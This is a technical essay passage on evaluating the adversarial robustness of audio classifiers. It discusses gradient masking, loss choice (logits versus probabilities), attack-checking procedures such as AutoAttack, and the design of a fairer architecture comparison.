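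A network without any defence can have the same problem. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. On three ordinary convolutional networks, PGD and two similar attacks failed on some images even with no limit on the size of the perturbation, because rounding error made the computed gradients exactly zero. A loss based on the difference between logits solved the problem. A study that used only PGD to compare these networks with others could have wrongly concluded that convolution made them more robust.

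Cross-entropy is prone to this failure because its gradient shrinks as the correct label's probability approaches one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated it on a published image classifier. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD had little effect. When they divided the logits by a constant, which changes no labels, the same attack worked far better. Their own loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is unaffected by such scaling:

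$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

$Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 4, 3 and 0, and the 4 belongs to the correct label, cello, the loss is −1/4. Multiplying the logits by five gives 20, 15 and 0, and the loss is −5/20, which is still −1/4. The Carlini-Wagner margin avoids softmax but still changes with the scale of the logits.

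### Checking the attack

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, collected checks that can expose a failing attack. These are the ones most relevant to comparing architectures:

| Check | Sign that the attack is failing |
|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | The success rate rises |
| Start from ten or more random points | Results differ much between starts |
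| Try several losses | One loss works where another fails |
| Use an attack that needs no gradients | It fools the model where the gradient attack could not |
| Use examples made for a similar model | They fool the model where the gradient attack could not |
| Remove the limit on size | Some attacks still fail |
| Try thousands of random perturbations of the same size | Random noise finds errors that the gradient attack missed |

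Gradient-free attacks are useful because gradient masking does not affect them in the same way. Some make random changes and keep those that help. Others start from a sound the model already mislabels and move it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. These attacks usually need many more queries and find larger perturbations, so a gradient attack that does worse than one of them is probably not working properly.

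The five-model study fails one of these checks. The Carlini-Wagner attack had no fixed limit on perturbation size but failed on five recordings against the dense-wav network. DeepFool fooled the same network on all 246 recordings, so those five failures were due to the attack rather than the network. The 2022 comparison of AudioSet models gives a stronger warning sign about the test, because random noise did more damage than FGSM on three of the four networks.

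Passing the checks is no guarantee either. Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient. Athalye and colleagues named five typical signs of masking, and other researchers then began to treat their absence as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that masking can occur without these signs.

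Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to make good testing automatic. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD with different losses, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and the gradient-free Square Attack. The PGD versions start with large steps, then halve the step size when progress stalls and continue from the best point found. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published image classifiers with AutoAttack. Nearly all had lower accuracy under attack than their developers had reported, and for 13 the gap was more than 10 percentage points.

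AutoAttack is still in common use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, uses it on 1,024 images per model. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes fixed-step PGD as the usual basis for reporting robustness and warns that results remain very sensitive to the attack's settings. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, finds no single procedure that handles gradient masking in every kind of system. Most of the audio studies comparing architectures used one or a few attacks with fixed settings and reported none of the convergence checks.

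### Logits against probabilities

In the five-model study, Subramanian and colleagues used logits to attack VGG13, CRNN and GCNN, but used probabilities to attack the DenseNets, which average eight softmax outputs. Using probabilities weakens an attack when a network is confident.

With two classes and a logit gap of $m$, the leading class has a probability of $p = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$. By the chain rule, the gradient of this probability is

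$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla m$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the classes tie and approaches zero as $p$ approaches one. DeepFool divides a gap by the length of its gradient, so a flattened gradient makes the step too long. When DeepFool uses probabilities, its first step has length $(2p-1)/\big(2p(1-p)\|\nabla m\|\big)$, whereas the true distance to the decision boundary is $m/\|\nabla m\|$ if the logits are linear.

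| Probability of the leading class | $p(1-p)$ | DeepFool's first step, relative to the true distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.21 | 1.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 10.8 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 72 |

VGG13's average probability on clean recordings was 0.69, and the DenseNets' was about 0.95. A step 3.2 times too long would cross the boundary at once, and DeepFool would stop with a perturbation 10 dB larger than necessary and a probability close to one for the new label. In the study, that probability averaged only about 0.5 on the DenseNets, so overshooting this large cannot have been typical. Real networks are not linear, and smaller overshoots could still have occurred.

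The Carlini-Wagner attack also does worse with probabilities than with logits, because no single value of its constant $c$ suits the whole search. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on digits, when out-of-range pixels were reset after every step, attacks using the logit gap reached a random target for every image, with an average L2 norm of 3.4. Attacks using the probability gap succeeded on 74% of images, with an average of 15.1. With their usual change of variables, the probability gap's average was slightly smaller than the logit gap's (3.2 against 3.5), but it succeeded on only 44% of the images, probably the easiest. The margin parameter also changes meaning, since two logits can differ by 5 but two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

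Both effects should make the DenseNets look harder to fool than they are. Dense-mel still needed smaller perturbations than VGG13, and a fairer attack would probably widen that gap. The comparison between dense-wav and VGG13 is much less certain. Under Carlini-Wagner, dense-wav's perturbations were 6.5 dB larger, or 2.1 times the amplitude. Using probabilities in the digit tests enlarged perturbations by more than that, so the choice of objective could account for the whole gap.

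Gradient saturation cannot easily explain the gap between the two DenseNets. Subramanian and colleagues attacked both through probabilities, and the networks' average probabilities on clean recordings, 0.952 and 0.943, give $p(1-p)$ values of 0.046 and 0.054. If anything, this difference should make dense-wav slightly easier to attack, yet it needed the larger perturbations. However, two networks with the same average can differ in how many recordings have a probability above 0.999, where the gradient almost disappears, and the study does not report that distribution.

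In their follow-up, Subramanian and colleagues suggest that using probabilities may also explain why noise and other alterations restored the DenseNets' labels more often than the other models'. They did not repeat the attack with a different objective to test this.

Such a test would not need a single logit layer. An attacker can average the eight softmax outputs and take the logarithm:

$$g(x) = \log \bar{p}_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} \log \bar{p}_i(x)$$

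For a network with one softmax, this objective is exactly the logit margin, because the shared denominator cancels. For a DenseNet, it is positive whenever the original label has the highest probability, and it does not flatten out as that probability approaches one. Computing it directly from the logits of the eight outputs would keep very small probabilities from rounding to zero. The same objective would then work for all five models.

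### A comparison that would isolate architecture

The choice of objective is only one of several differences that could pass for an effect of architecture.

| Difference | In the five-model study | A fairer comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Logits for three models, probabilities for two | The log-probability margin for every model |
| Training | Two teams with different forms of mixup | The same data, augmentation and training length |
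| Clean accuracy | 80.9% to 89.9% | Similar accuracy, and only recordings that every model labels correctly |
| Preprocessing | Two different hops, or no spectrogram | One front end for all, with other front ends as a separate experiment |
| Depth and size | Different between the two families, and between the two DenseNets | Similar depth and number of parameters |
| Training runs | One per model | At least five per architecture |
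| Recordings | Six per class | Several hundred in total, the same ones for each model |
| Stopping | DeepFool stops just past the boundary, while the margin for Carlini-Wagner is unreported | Shrink every successful perturbation until it only just works |

Training length belongs on this list because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that training beyond the lowest training loss sometimes made their networks slightly more accurate but much easier to fool. If one team stops training earlier than another, its network may look more robust for that reason alone.

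Testing on more recordings cannot make up for having too few training runs. Suppose that retraining the same network with different random starting weights changes its average SNR by about 1 dB. The difference between two architectures, each trained once, then has a standard error of at least 1.4 dB, even with a million recordings. With five runs of each, the standard error falls to about 0.6 dB. Most of the gaps between VGG13, CRNN and GCNN are 1.5 dB or less, so a single run of each cannot establish them.

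The experiment could start from VGG13 and change one block at a time, as Iqbal and colleagues did. The block could be plain convolution, gated convolution, a recurrent layer or self-attention, with widths adjusted to keep parameter counts similar. The recurrent version should be tested with both four steps and every frame as input, since sequence length may matter more than recurrence itself. The same training settings may suit some blocks better than others, so a second round with settings tuned for each architecture would show whether the ranking depends on those settings.

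A comparison of raw audio with spectrograms should change only the front end. For raw audio, learned filters could produce an array of the same shape as the log-mel spectrogram, so that the later layers can stay the same.

Each model should face several attacks that all change the waveform and use the same amount of computation. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, measure computation by counting forward and backward passes through the network instead of steps. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on images and found that versions of the same attack in different libraries could give very different results. Five implementations contained programming errors, and many returned the last example they had computed instead of the best one, so the benchmark keeps the best.

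The result for each recording should be the smallest successful perturbation from any of the attacks. This also prevents findings such as "A is more robust to PGD and B to Carlini-Wagner", which Carlini and colleagues consider useless. The attacks should include adversarial examples made for the other models, which can reveal when a white-box attack using the network's own gradients has missed a smaller successful perturbation.

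The main result would be a curve of success rate against SNR for each architecture, with white noise as a control. The median SNR is a better summary than the average because it can include failed attacks, counted as needing a larger perturbation than any that succeeded. Reporting the margin and the length of its gradient separately would help explain any remaining difference. If the smallest perturbation found is much larger than the first-order estimate, either the network curves sharply near that recording or the attack has not found the nearest point on the boundary. Running the attack with more steps and new starting points can help distinguish these two cases.
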